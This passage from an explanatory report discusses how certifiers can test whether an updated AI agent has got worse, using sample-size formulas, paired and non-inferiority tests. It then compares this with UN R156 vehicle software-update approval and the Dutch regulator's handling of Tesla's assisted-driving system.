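To detect a real move from 70% to 75%, the certifier needs many more tasks. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change (its "power"), the number per version is

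n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, which would worry a certifier more, takes about 1,370 tasks. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Liu and colleagues calculate that a test with 100 tasks per version can reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

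Repeating tests of this size would be expensive for a vendor that edits its prompt every week. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on SWE-bench Verified, so running 1,250 tasks on each of two versions would cost about $8,000. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a single check of 50 scenarios, with 100 runs each, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. A vendor can reduce the number of runs by analysing results as they arrive and stopping when the evidence is strong enough, which cut runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

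Choosing tasks carefully also helps. Bulut simulated a test that picks each task to match the agent's estimated ability so far. After 25 tasks, it predicted the score on all 500 SWE-bench tasks with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the plain pass rate on 25 random tasks. But this works only if many agents have already attempted the tasks, because their results are needed to estimate each task's difficulty. A certifier with a private set of job applications would not have those results.

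### Testing both versions on the same tasks

A more efficient way to compare two versions is to give them the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be hard, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. Miller shows that this pairing reduces the variance of the difference whenever the two versions tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

For tasks with a pass or a fail, the saving depends on how often the versions disagree. Let d be the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails, and let g be the gap between their scores. Miller's formula then becomes

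n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

For a gap of five points, this gives:

| Share of tasks on which the versions disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 40% (successes unrelated, at 70% and 75%) | 1,250 |
| 31% (Opus 4.5 in the two CORE-Bench scaffolds) | 960 |
| 11% (a pair of SWE-bench entries in Liu and colleagues) | 330 |

Pairing should therefore save the most tasks when the change is small. A reworded prompt will probably leave most answers unchanged, while a new scaffold may produce so many disagreements that pairing saves only a quarter of the tasks. The certifier also has to keep the result for every task, because this comparison can't be made from the old total.

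Some disagreements come from chance, and running each task several times averages them out. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because they don't add new questions.

Related tasks cause a different problem. If the 200 applications all came from five vacancies, an agent that misread one job description might get 40 of them wrong together, so the test would provide far less information than 200 unrelated cases. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

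Reusing tasks can also make scores misleading. Nadgir and colleagues point out that developers adjust prompts, tools and time limits in response to failures on a benchmark, which can raise the score without making the agent better at other work. A vendor that sees the same 200 applications before every update could do this unintentionally. A certifier can reduce the risk by keeping the tasks secret or by testing both versions of the agent on new ones.

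### Showing that an agent has not got worse

A vendor's report of "no significant difference" after a re-test is often weak evidence that the two versions perform equally well. Suppose the old version passes 70 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 62 of 100 different tasks. The difference is not significant (p = 0.23), but the 95% confidence interval for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 21 percentage points to a gain of 5, so the test hasn't ruled out a large drop. Accepting such reports also rewards vendors for testing less, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference.

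Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. Yet the top and bottom entries are 8.8 points apart. They say their results do not establish equivalence, since they had not set a margin for how much difference would matter.

A non-inferiority test starts from such a margin and puts the burden of proof on the new version. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with human experts at working out how software functions, uses one for this reason: "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same." Let D be the new version's score minus the old version's, and let Δ be the largest acceptable loss. The two hypotheses are

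H₀: D ≤ −Δ (the new version is unacceptably worse)

H₁: D > −Δ (any loss is smaller than Δ)

The new version passes only if the data rule out H₀. To check this, the tester calculates a confidence interval for D and sees whether its lower end is above −Δ. A small test now makes passing harder because it gives a wider interval.

For the screening agent, a natural choice for Δ is 2.5 points, the distance between its January score and the 90% minimum. Suppose the new version is also right on 185 of the same 200 applications, but the two versions disagree on ten, with each right on five of them. The observed difference is zero, with a standard error of √10/200, or 1.6 points. The lower end of the 95% interval is therefore −3.1 points, which is below −2.5, so the new version fails to show non-inferiority despite getting the same score. At that rate of disagreement, the test would need about 630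 applications to give the new version an 80% chance of passing, assuming its true success rate had not changed.

The January result of 92.5% is exact for the 200 applications tested, but as an estimate for similar future applications, it has a 95% interval of about 88% to 95%. Showing that the new version is nearly as good as the old one can't remove that uncertainty. If the certificate is meant to cover future applications, the certifier would do better to test the new version directly against the 90% minimum, with a larger sample.

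An agent can fail a non-inferiority test even if it hasn't got worse. *CoVeR* (2026) tests a lower-budget version of a search agent against the full-budget version, and one comparison with a one-point margin stayed unresolved because the test was too small. Bhardwaj recommends a separate verdict of "inconclusive" for such cases. A certification scheme would then need a rule for the certificate's status while the vendor collects more data.

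With enough data and a reasonable margin, these tests can distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which checks that performance neither rises nor falls by more than a set margin. With 635 paired cases and a five-point margin, one GPT-5.3 set-up passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The best GPT-4.1 set-up did not pass and would have needed a margin of twelve points.

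The certifier must choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise a vendor whose agent might have lost six points could declare that seven is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

Small losses can also add up. If the margin is two points and the vendor compares each version with the one before, the agent could lose nearly 20 points over ten updates without failing a test. Comparing each new version with the one the certifier originally approved avoids this, but the vendor has to keep the original in working order. This may be impossible if that version runs on a rented model that its developer later withdraws.

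For an upper-limit claim, the danger is that the agent improves, so the test has to rule out a gain rather than a loss. Suppose the screening agent identified no applicants from 200 records in the January test. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and supporting the certified limit of 1% would take about 300 records without a success. Those records would support the limit only for an agent without web search. If the vendor adds a search tool, the certifier has to restart the count and make a serious attempt to get the agent to use the tool.

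## How do vehicle regulators decide whether a software update needs new approval?

A certifier who can't re-test an agent after every change needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new test. Vehicle regulators have had such a rule since January 2021. Authorities approve cars with the software they have at the time, but carmakers send them new software years after selling them, sometimes to add driving functions.

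These decisions build on type approval, in which an authority confirms before sale that a type of vehicle or vehicle system meets set requirements. The maker can then build as many copies as it likes. A single car has separate approvals for its brakes, steering, lights and much else, each under its own regulation. Countries agree on many of these regulations at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Steering, for instance, comes under UN Regulation No. 79.

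UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or UN R156, applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that allow software updates. It counts a changed configuration parameter as an update, so a change like the screening agent's new step limit would count as one.

### A certificate for the maker and an approval for the vehicle

UN R156 requires two approvals. The first is a certificate for the maker's software update management system (SUMS), the audited processes it uses to assess, record and deliver updates. The maker submits documents and a signed declaration, then must show the authority, or a testing body acting for it, that the processes exist and meet the requirements. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) carries out this assessment. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) describes the approach as very different from conventional vehicle regulation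 because it relies on audits and interviews.

Under UN R156, the certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time during that period and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate merely expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

The second approval is for the vehicle type, and the maker can't apply for it without a SUMS certificate. The authority tests a representative vehicle to see whether the maker has built in the protections it documented. The vehicle must reject tampered updates. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Before the update starts, the vehicle must have enough power to finish it, and the user must be able to find out what it will change.

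Neither approval covers how well the car steers. A separate approval under Regulation No. 79 does, and new steering software can undermine it even if the update arrives safely and installs correctly. Much of UN R156 is therefore a procedure for identifying when an update affects an approval the car holds under another regulation.

### The questions about every update

The maker must have a process for assessing each update and recording the answers. Three paragraphs of UN R156 contain the main questions.

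Paragraph 7.1.1.8 requires the maker to work out whether the update affects any approved systems, and in particular whether it alters a parameter that defines the system or that the authority used in approving it. The top speed at which a lane-keeping function operates could be such a parameter.

Paragraph 7.1.1.9 concerns functions. The maker must determine whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or switched off at the time of approval, or whether it changes or disables anything else that legislation defines. The word "enables" matters because a car can leave the factory with dormant code that the maker activates later. The maker must also consider whether:

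- entries in the information package (the file of documents and test reports behind the approval) need to change
- the test results no longer cover the vehicle
- a changed function affects the vehicle's approval.

Paragraph 7.1.1.10 is broader, covering effects on any other system the vehicle needs for safe and continued operation, and any functionality the update adds or alters compared with when the vehicle was registered. A car registered two years after its type was approved may have had newer software from the start, so comparing an update with the car as registered can give a different result from comparing it with the type as approved.

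Both comparisons use a fixed reference point, which gives some protection against small changes adding up over many updates. The protection is weaker for performance than for functions, because an update could make lane-keeping slightly less smooth without adding a function or altering a parameter.

Certifiers of AI agents also face the question about test results, but UN R156 gives no statistical method for answering it, and sets no margin or sample size. The maker's engineers have to reason from what the original tests measured. This is easier for a steering system with specified physical limits than for driver-assistance software such as Tesla's, whose behaviour depends on a trained model.

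The maker must also identify which other systems depend on the updated one. It must check the update against the last known hardware and software of every vehicle due to receive it, because an update that is harmless on the test car can still fail on a car with an older control unit.

The maker then keeps a record of the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether the update changes their compliance. The record must also state whether the maker sought approval, so an auditor can later examine a decision not to seek it.

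### Revision, extension or new approval

If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documentation that UN R156 requires, the maker must notify the authority that granted the approval. Under paragraph 8.1, the authority can either accept that the modified vehicle still complies with the earlier approval or require a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and informs the other countries that apply the regulation. Paragraph 8.1 covers only the approval under UN R156 itself, so it would apply if a maker redesigned the way its cars receive updates. The regulations for steering, braking and other systems have similar clauses.

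*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the European Union's main law on approving cars, distinguishes three kinds of outcome.

A revision is the lightest kind of amendment. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the authority designates an amendment a revision when the recorded details have changed but the approved type still complies, so no inspections or tests need to be repeated. The authority then reissues the affected pages of the information package. The corresponding EU law for motorcycles applies the same criterion in its chapter *Amendments to EU type-approvals*.

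An extension of approval is a recorded amendment that lets an existing approval cover a changed product. The authority uses one when the change calls for further inspections or tests, when information on the approval certificate changes, or when new legal requirements start to apply to the vehicle type. If the vehicle passes, the authority issues an updated certificate with the next extension number.

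If a change is too large for an extension, the authority must refuse to amend the approval and ask the maker to apply for a new one. Whether this happens depends largely on how the relevant regulation defines a vehicle type. Under UN R156, vehicles belong to one type if they share the maker's designation and the essential design of their update processes. A car that received software in a fundamentally different way would be a different type, even if it looked identical.

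These decisions depend on whether an update changes an approved parameter, function or test result, not on the size of the change. "Substantial modification" is the test in the EU AI Act, not in UN R156. A maker could rewrite most of its steering code and keep its approval if no approved parameter, function or test result changed, but altering one threshold could require an extension. Even a clear safety improvement can require an extension if it puts the car outside its old test results.

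### A number for the approved software

UN R156 provides an identifier, the RXSWIN, that lets inspectors tell which approval a car's current software belongs to. It represents the software that matters to the vehicle's approval under a given UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so the identifier for steering is the R79SWIN. One identifier can represent the software on several control units.

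For each RXSWIN, the maker keeps a register that auditors can inspect. The register lists all the relevant software before and after an update, with version numbers and data for checking that the files are intact. These data may include hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. If a file changes, its hash almost certainly changes too. The maker must also be able to check that the software on a component matches the register.

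The RXSWIN changes less often than the software. Under paragraph 7.2.1.2.1, the maker must update it when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. If the software changes but the approval doesn't, the register gets a new version and hash while the RXSWIN stays the same. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore lawfully run different steering software. Checking which code an approval covers requires the register, because the RXSWIN identifies only the approval. This distinction would also matter for any similar identifier for agents.

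Garages and inspectors must be able to read the RXSWIN through the car's standard diagnostic port, and the maker must protect it against unauthorised changes. The original version of UN R156 lets a maker choose not to store the RXSWIN on the vehicle. In that case the maker declares the software versions to the authority, links them to the relevant approvals, and updates the declaration whenever a version changes.

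### Three updates to one car

Suppose a carmaker plans three software updates for the same car model. One stops the radio app from crashing. Another fixes a fault that fills the steering unit's memory with duplicate error messages. The last lets the lane-keeping function steer more sharply, so it can keep the car in its lane on tighter bends.

| | Entertainment fix | Steering fix | Steering change |
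|---|---|---|---|
| Touches approved software? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alters an approval parameter or function? | No | No | Yes |
| Do the old tests still cover the car? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Maker records the update | Maker records the update; perhaps a revision | Extension or new approval |
| R79SWIN | Same | Same | New |
| Steering register | Same | New version and hash | New version and hash under the new number |

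The entertainment fix is simple only if the radio app is isolated from the car's other systems. In many cars, one screen shows the radio, the speed and the view from the reversing camera. EU approval covers speedometers and reversing detection, so if the repaired app used more of the screen's computing power and delayed the speed display, the update would affect an approved system. The maker therefore has to trace dependencies before it can answer "no" in the first row.

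The steering fix changes approved software, but the maker has good reason to think the test results still hold because the steering responds exactly as before. The maker runs its own verification, records its reasoning and adds the new version to the register. If the information package names the old software version, the maker has to report the change, and an EU authority could handle it as a revision, but the R79SWIN would still not change.

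When a software update changes an approved steering system, the manufacturer submits the change to the approval authority before releasing it to customers. Zastrow (2021) gives an example in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, written from the perspective of the carmakers' association OICA, whose technical committee he chaired. Steering approval 00322 moves from extension 00 to extension 01, and the steering software's identification number, the R79SWIN, changes from 0023 to 0024. The manufacturer then informs the authorities that it may install software 0024 on cars already on the road. Owners may be told that an update is available, and the car installs it through a secured process. The registration certificate is also changed if necessary. At the car's next periodic inspection, an inspector can read the R79SWIN and check that it is authorised.

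The steering fix is the hardest of the three to copy for an AI agent. A vendor that rewords a system prompt might also believe that the old tests still hold, but it has no equivalent of the unchanged steering angle to show this. It would need a paired or non-inferiority test, as described earlier.

### Cars already on the road

Type approval law mainly covers vehicles before registration. After that, national registration law also applies, and countries have not always treated updates the same way. In 2021, Zastrow listed harmonising these national laws as an open problem. The UN working group on cyber security and software updates received a comparison of national rules in 2022 and a survey summary in 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

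The EU made UN R156 part of the approval of whole vehicles in stages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) gives the reason: updates may affect other approved systems, so makers should manage them as part of keeping production in line with the approval. The dates are:

- **July 2022:** new vehicle types whose makers carry out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics
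- **July 2024:** all new types, and all new vehicles from makers that carry out such updates
- **July 2026:** all new complete vehicles
- **July 2029:** new "completed" vehicles, which are built in stages, such as a van chassis that another company turns into an ambulance.

Small series and special-purpose vehicles have a separate timetable.

These dates do not settle how an old approval should apply to a car that receives updates for ten or fifteen years. An approval normally has to be right when the vehicle goes on sale, but an updated car also has to comply at several later points. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2025 officials discussed an action plan that would create a numbering system for update-related extensions and examine how updates affect existing approvals.

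Suppose a carmaker has been building a model since 2022. By 2026 the steering rules are stricter, and new cars have a different steering motor. The 2022 and 2026 cars may need different software updates, and different rules may apply to each update. If the carmaker then stops building the model, the older cars still need updates, but it becomes unclear whether anyone can extend an approval for a vehicle no longer in production.

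GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) summarises a plan to deal with both problems in the regulations on braking, steering and several other systems. Makers could apply for separate approvals for registered and new vehicles, without repeating tests where that is avoidable. Production would not count as definitively discontinued while the maker intended to obtain approval extensions for cars on the road.

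This plan is not yet law. The UK's representative introduced it in September 2026 at GRVA, the UN working party that handles automated and connected vehicles. GRVA asked for a set of amendments to be circulated at its next session. A parallel proposal from June 2026 covers rules on noise and tyres, among others, and was under formal review when GlobalAutoRegs listed it. In February 2026, OICA questioned the value of adding RXSWIN provisions to every regulation and warned of circular references to UN R156. France, which had presented a review of the relevant regulations, replied that the work had no specific deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

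### The 01 series of amendments

In November 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body above GRVA, adopted the 01 series of amendments to UN R156. GlobalAutoRegs records 42 votes in favour and none against. No country applying the regulation objected in the following six months, so the amendments became binding on those countries on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026). In the EU, publication in the Official Journal completes the process, according to the European Commission (2025).

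The main change concerns the RXSWIN, which the working group's current terms of reference describe as mandated by the 01 series. The original text sets rules for vehicle types that use one, which allows for types that don't. An April 2024 draft would also have let countries phase out the first registration of vehicles without one by 2028. A working-group paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs interprets the new duty as covering every approval the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system.

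Manufacturers may have to change their software update management systems (SUMS) to meet the new requirements. The declaration and certificate under the 01 series therefore identify that series, and in January 2026 GRVA approved a supplement that does the same for documents under the original version. A proposed revision of the official, non-binding guidance went to the World Forum for its June 2026 session.

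Some practical questions remain open. In September 2026, Japan asked whether manufacturers can carry out updates that affect an approval if the relevant system's regulation does not yet refer to the common RXSWIN provisions. It also proposed that manufacturers no longer have to send the authority a new declaration after every version change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's later proposal, dated 20 November, keeps the updated declarations but also requires a link between the software versions on the vehicle and the RXSWIN. The link would help an inspector whose reader shows only a version number. The proposal was still before the working group.

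### Who checks the maker's judgement?

For every update, the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether the old tests still cover the car. If it concludes that they do, the authority may not hear about the update at the time. This lets manufacturers release thousands of minor fixes without waiting for officials, but it also gives the decision to the party that would save time and money by deciding that no new approval is needed.

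The first safeguard is the SUMS audit, which examines how the maker reaches such decisions before it can get a vehicle type approved. Afterwards, the authority can inspect the records and the register. UN R156 also requires the authority to review the maker's decisions periodically, especially decisions not to report an update, though it may review only a sample. A maker that fails these checks could lose its SUMS certificate. It then could not get its next model approved under UN R156, and so could not sell that model in the EU.

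Roadside or periodic inspections are a much weaker check on the maker's judgement. Suppose the maker wrongly decides that a steering update needs no extension. The R79SWIN stays at 0023, and the inspector's reader shows 0023, as expected. An inspector can use the number to detect software that belongs to an unauthorised approval state, but not to detect that the maker put the wrong software under an authorised number. That would require examining the maker's reasoning or testing the car again.

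The auditors may also work for a different authority from the one that approved the vehicle. Germany reported that this split caused problems with assessment and enforcement in one case. Together with France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK, it proposed in 2026 that the same authority should issue both the SUMS certificate and the vehicle approval. Industry groups object that a management system covers a whole company, so a maker that uses several approval authorities would need to have the same system approved several times. They would rather let authorities agree to accept each other's certificates and record this in the approval documents. The working group discussed the dispute in September 2026 without reaching consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

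Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the register, since the access details appear to go only to that authority. Without access, an official in another country could read a car's R79SWIN but be unable to look up the software it identifies.

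## What happened when an approved AI driving system was changed?

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla driver-assistance system that depends on a trained model, and in November it approved changes to the system. The case shows how the update rules apply to a product that is more like an AI agent than a steering motor is.

Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. It steers, controls speed and handles many other driving tasks, but the driver remains responsible. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* places it at level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must be able to take control at any time. According to RDW, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that they are watching the road and able to steer again immediately. If a driver is inattentive, the system gives warnings and eventually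 cannot be switched on for a while.

### A provisional approval

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the requirements for driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while a human supervises. Tesla's system, which lets people drive with their hands off the wheel and eyes on the road, does not fully comply with the regulation, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. RDW therefore combined an approval under Regulation No. 171 with an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is as safe as those rules require.

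This kind of approval is provisional. RDW's decision of 10 April is valid only in the Netherlands until the EU countries vote on it together, but other countries can recognise it in the meantime. Finland did so in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*), and Jakobi counted twelve countries that had done so by 2 December.

The exemption also makes later changes harder to judge. If a system meets a written requirement, an engineer can check an update against the same requirement. For the exempted features, the only reference point is the evidence that originally persuaded RDW, most of which is confidential.

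### The evidence for the approval

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing, on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system on. Most of that distance must have been driven outside the 3,000 hours of testing, since covering it in that time would require an average speed of 600 km/h. Much of the data presumably came from Tesla.

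RDW compared data from test vehicles using the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it. The comparison did not include the American version. RDW says the European and American software versions and functions are not comparable one-to-one, so a buyer can learn little about one from an approval of the other, even though both had the same name.

In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", a weaker claim of the kind a non-inferiority test would try to show. The weaker claim is enough for Article 39. RDW gave the same reason both times, the strict monitoring of the driver. Its claim is therefore about the car and its supervised driver together, and a weaker monitoring system could make it false without any change to how the car drives.

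Regulation No. 171 also requires monitoring after approval. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla must tell RDW about safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year. For now, RDW requires the reports monthly. RDW said in its June explanation that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direcao assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had still not needed to intervene.

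This is encouraging, but it only rules out fairly common problems. If no incident occurs in n kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 24 million km, the limit is about one incident per 8 million km, and fatal crashes on European roads are much rarer than that. RDW also does not define "relevant".

### Criticism of the data

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW to publish the evidence that the system makes roads safer, particularly evidence of benefits beyond those of the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. ETSC knew of no convincing evidence that assisted driving makes roads safer. It also asked how well the sensors cope with a driver holding a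 phone, how quickly people react when their hands are off the wheel, and whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other EU countries.

Some of the questions were about the American version. US regulators were investigating whether it misses red lights and fails to notice when its cameras are dazzled. In March 2026, US investigators had also concluded that relying too much on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a letter to the European Commission, objected that outsiders could not tell how RDW had dealt with these concerns. The European software is different, as RDW can fairly answer, and may not have the same faults, but drivers who use it probably also tend to stop paying attention.

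In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that the company had published itself. Independent researchers called the figures misleading marketing, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026). *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted were critical. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval.

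RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW said it checked how Tesla collected the European data and whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its data experts then reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and RDW used its own tests to further check the company's figures.

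This answers the charge that RDW simply believed Tesla's marketing, but it doesn't let anyone else check the conclusion. The comparison between cars with and without the system could favour the system if, for example, trained test drivers supervised it while ordinary owners drove the other cars. RDW may well have corrected for this, but it has not published the analysis, and it points out that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

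Testing on this scale is also expensive, which gives the company seeking approval a reason to want less of it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Reuters obtained emails showing that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. If a company as large as Tesla objects to paying for one review, few companies will volunteer to repeat one after every update.

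### The changes in November

The April version let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, so the car could drive at 150 km/h where the limit was 100. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on EU countries to reject this function and another speed-related one. Germany's transport ministry then agreed with Tesla on a margin of 10%. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that Tesla also offered to drop the name Full Self-Driving, which critics thought made drivers overestimate the system.

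On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and the maximum speed margin is 10%, or 110 km/h where the limit is 100 km/h. The fullest account, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the margin returns to zero every time the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default. Tesla delivers the changes over the air to cars with its fourth-generation hardware.

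RDW did not treat this as an extension of the approval. According to 凤凰网, RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives, and would have no unexpected effects. The original approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW saw no need to amend it. It informed the nine other countries that had adopted its decision. 凤凰网's account describes an assessment but no new test runs. RDW itself says only that it "assessed and approved" the changes.

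An authority can cut the permitted speed margin from 50% to 10% without amending the approval because the new range lies entirely inside the old one. This holds even though the margin sounds like the kind of parameter that UN R156 asks makers to look for. If RDW's tests supported driving at up to 50% above the limit, they also supported driving at up to 10% above it. An increase from 10% to 50% would have been very different, because tests that supported the smaller margin might not have supported the larger one.

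This reasoning is sound for a limit on speed, provided that the rest of the software stayed the same. Even then, a tighter limit can cause problems. The German ministry accepted the 10% margin partly because driving slightly over the speed limit can sometimes help traffic flow. For an agent, the same argument supports a claim about the most it can do, but not a claim about the least it will do. A lower step limit can't help the screening agent identify more applicants, but it can leave some applications unread.

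Other changes are poorly documented. Jakobi says two further restrictions are already in place: drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the attention warnings come earlier. Neither appears in 凤凰网's account of the November decision, and Jakobi does not connect them to a particular RDW decision. RDW's safety claim rests on the supervision of the driver, which both restrictions affect, so it would be useful to know whether anyone tested them.

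RDW's explanations of the approval also don't list the software versions it covers. Tesla may have sent other updates to Dutch cars between April and November. UN R156 would not have required Tesla to tell RDW at the time about fixes that didn't affect the approval. Outsiders can't tell how many such updates there were or whether Tesla correctly judged that they didn't affect the approval.

Inspecting the car would not help much either. RDW did not change the approval, so a car with the 50% margin and a car with the 10% margin could lawfully show the same RXSWIN.

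### The vote in the EU

EU countries are due to consider the system on 15 December 2026. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in November that the discussion had been postponed. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, which had long been sceptical, will vote in favour. Germany and Italy have also said they support approval, so Tesla has the support of the EU's three most populous countries.

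The countries will vote on a slightly different product from the one RDW approved in April. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before the system can be used across the EU, according to Jakobi. Most of these changes seem to make the system more cautious, so the old evidence probably still counts for a lot. But political negotiation, rather than new testing, seems to have determined what changed.

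If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. The cars would then lose their approval without any change to their software.

### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

Regulation No. 171 is written for systems that a driver supervises. In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a UN regulation for automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision. A short list of tests can't cover every situation such a system might meet on the road, so the regulation relies on a safety case, an audited management system and in-service monitoring.

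A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one part of it, a maker might argue that the car stops for pedestrians at night, citing track tests, simulations and road data. The audit examines whether the maker has sound processes for producing such arguments and keeping them up to date, much as the audit of a software update management system examines the maker's processes for updates. In-service monitoring then checks the argument against what happens on the road.

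UN R156 already requires makers to check whether new software affects an approval under another UN regulation, and this regulation adds one more approval to check. A safety case makes this easier because it shows which evidence supports which claim. If an update repairs the code that stores error messages, the maker can show that no claim depends on that code. But when an update retrains the model that recognises pedestrians, every claim that relies on recognising them needs new evidence, even if the maker only wanted the car to react better to cyclists. Retraining can affect so many claims that the maker may have to redo most of the safety case.

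Frequent updates also weaken in-service monitoring, because kilometres driven with old software are only indirect evidence about new software. Between the April approval and mid-June, Dutch Teslas drove roughly 360,000 km a day with the system on. At that rate, a version used for four weeks would collect about 10 million km. If no incidents occurred over that distance, the maker could rule out only incident rates above about one per 3.3 million km. The maker could add the kilometres from earlier versions, but only by assuming that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is what the monitoring was supposed to check.

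### How far the comparison with agents goes

Vehicle regulations list the characteristics that matter, such as steering, braking and the monitoring of the driver, so an authority can check whether an update affects one of them. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose agent, which might both sort job applications and write code. Even the screening agent, which has only one job, can gain a new ability from a web search tool that nobody thought to regulate.

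This difference is easy to overstate, because driving is open-ended too, and no test programme can include every junction, cyclist and snowstorm in Europe. When Traficom, the Finnish authority, assessed Tesla's system, it looked at sudden mistakes and slippery roads, and worried that a driver would have to reach for a wheel that was already moving. But people broadly agree on what bad driving is. A crash or a missed red light is a failure in every country, and someone usually notices it, whereas an employer may never find out that the screening agent rejected a good applicant.

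Driving also produces evidence faster. About 40,000 Dutch cars were using the same product on public roads, so RDW could learn something from each month's report. Two customers of one agent vendor may have different prompts, tools and permissions, so the record of one customer's agent is weaker evidence about the other's.

The biggest difference is probably who is responsible for the product. Tesla makes the car, trains the model, writes the software around it and sends out the updates. Other carmakers buy many parts from suppliers, but the maker is still responsible to the authority for the whole vehicle. RDW could ask one company about the speed margin, and that company could change every car.

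No single company is responsible for the whole screening agent. The vendor writes the prompt, another firm develops Larch, a third runs the CV parser, and the recruiter's employer can remove the sign-off. A law could make the vendor responsible for all of these, as vehicle law does with carmakers. The vendor would then need contracts requiring its suppliers to announce changes in advance, or at least to keep old versions available. A large model developer with thousands of customers might refuse such terms. Without them, the vendor could be responsible for a parser update it didn't know about.

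The vehicle approach transfers best to the fixed limits around an agent, such as its step limit, its list of tools and the rule that a recruiter must approve each email. These resemble the speed margin because an assessor can compare the old and new values to see whether the new limit is tighter, and often decide without running a test. How well the agent judges a CV is more like how well the car recognises a pedestrian, which has to be tested. RDW took more than 18 months to assess the driving system once.

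## When does EU law treat a changed AI system as a new one?

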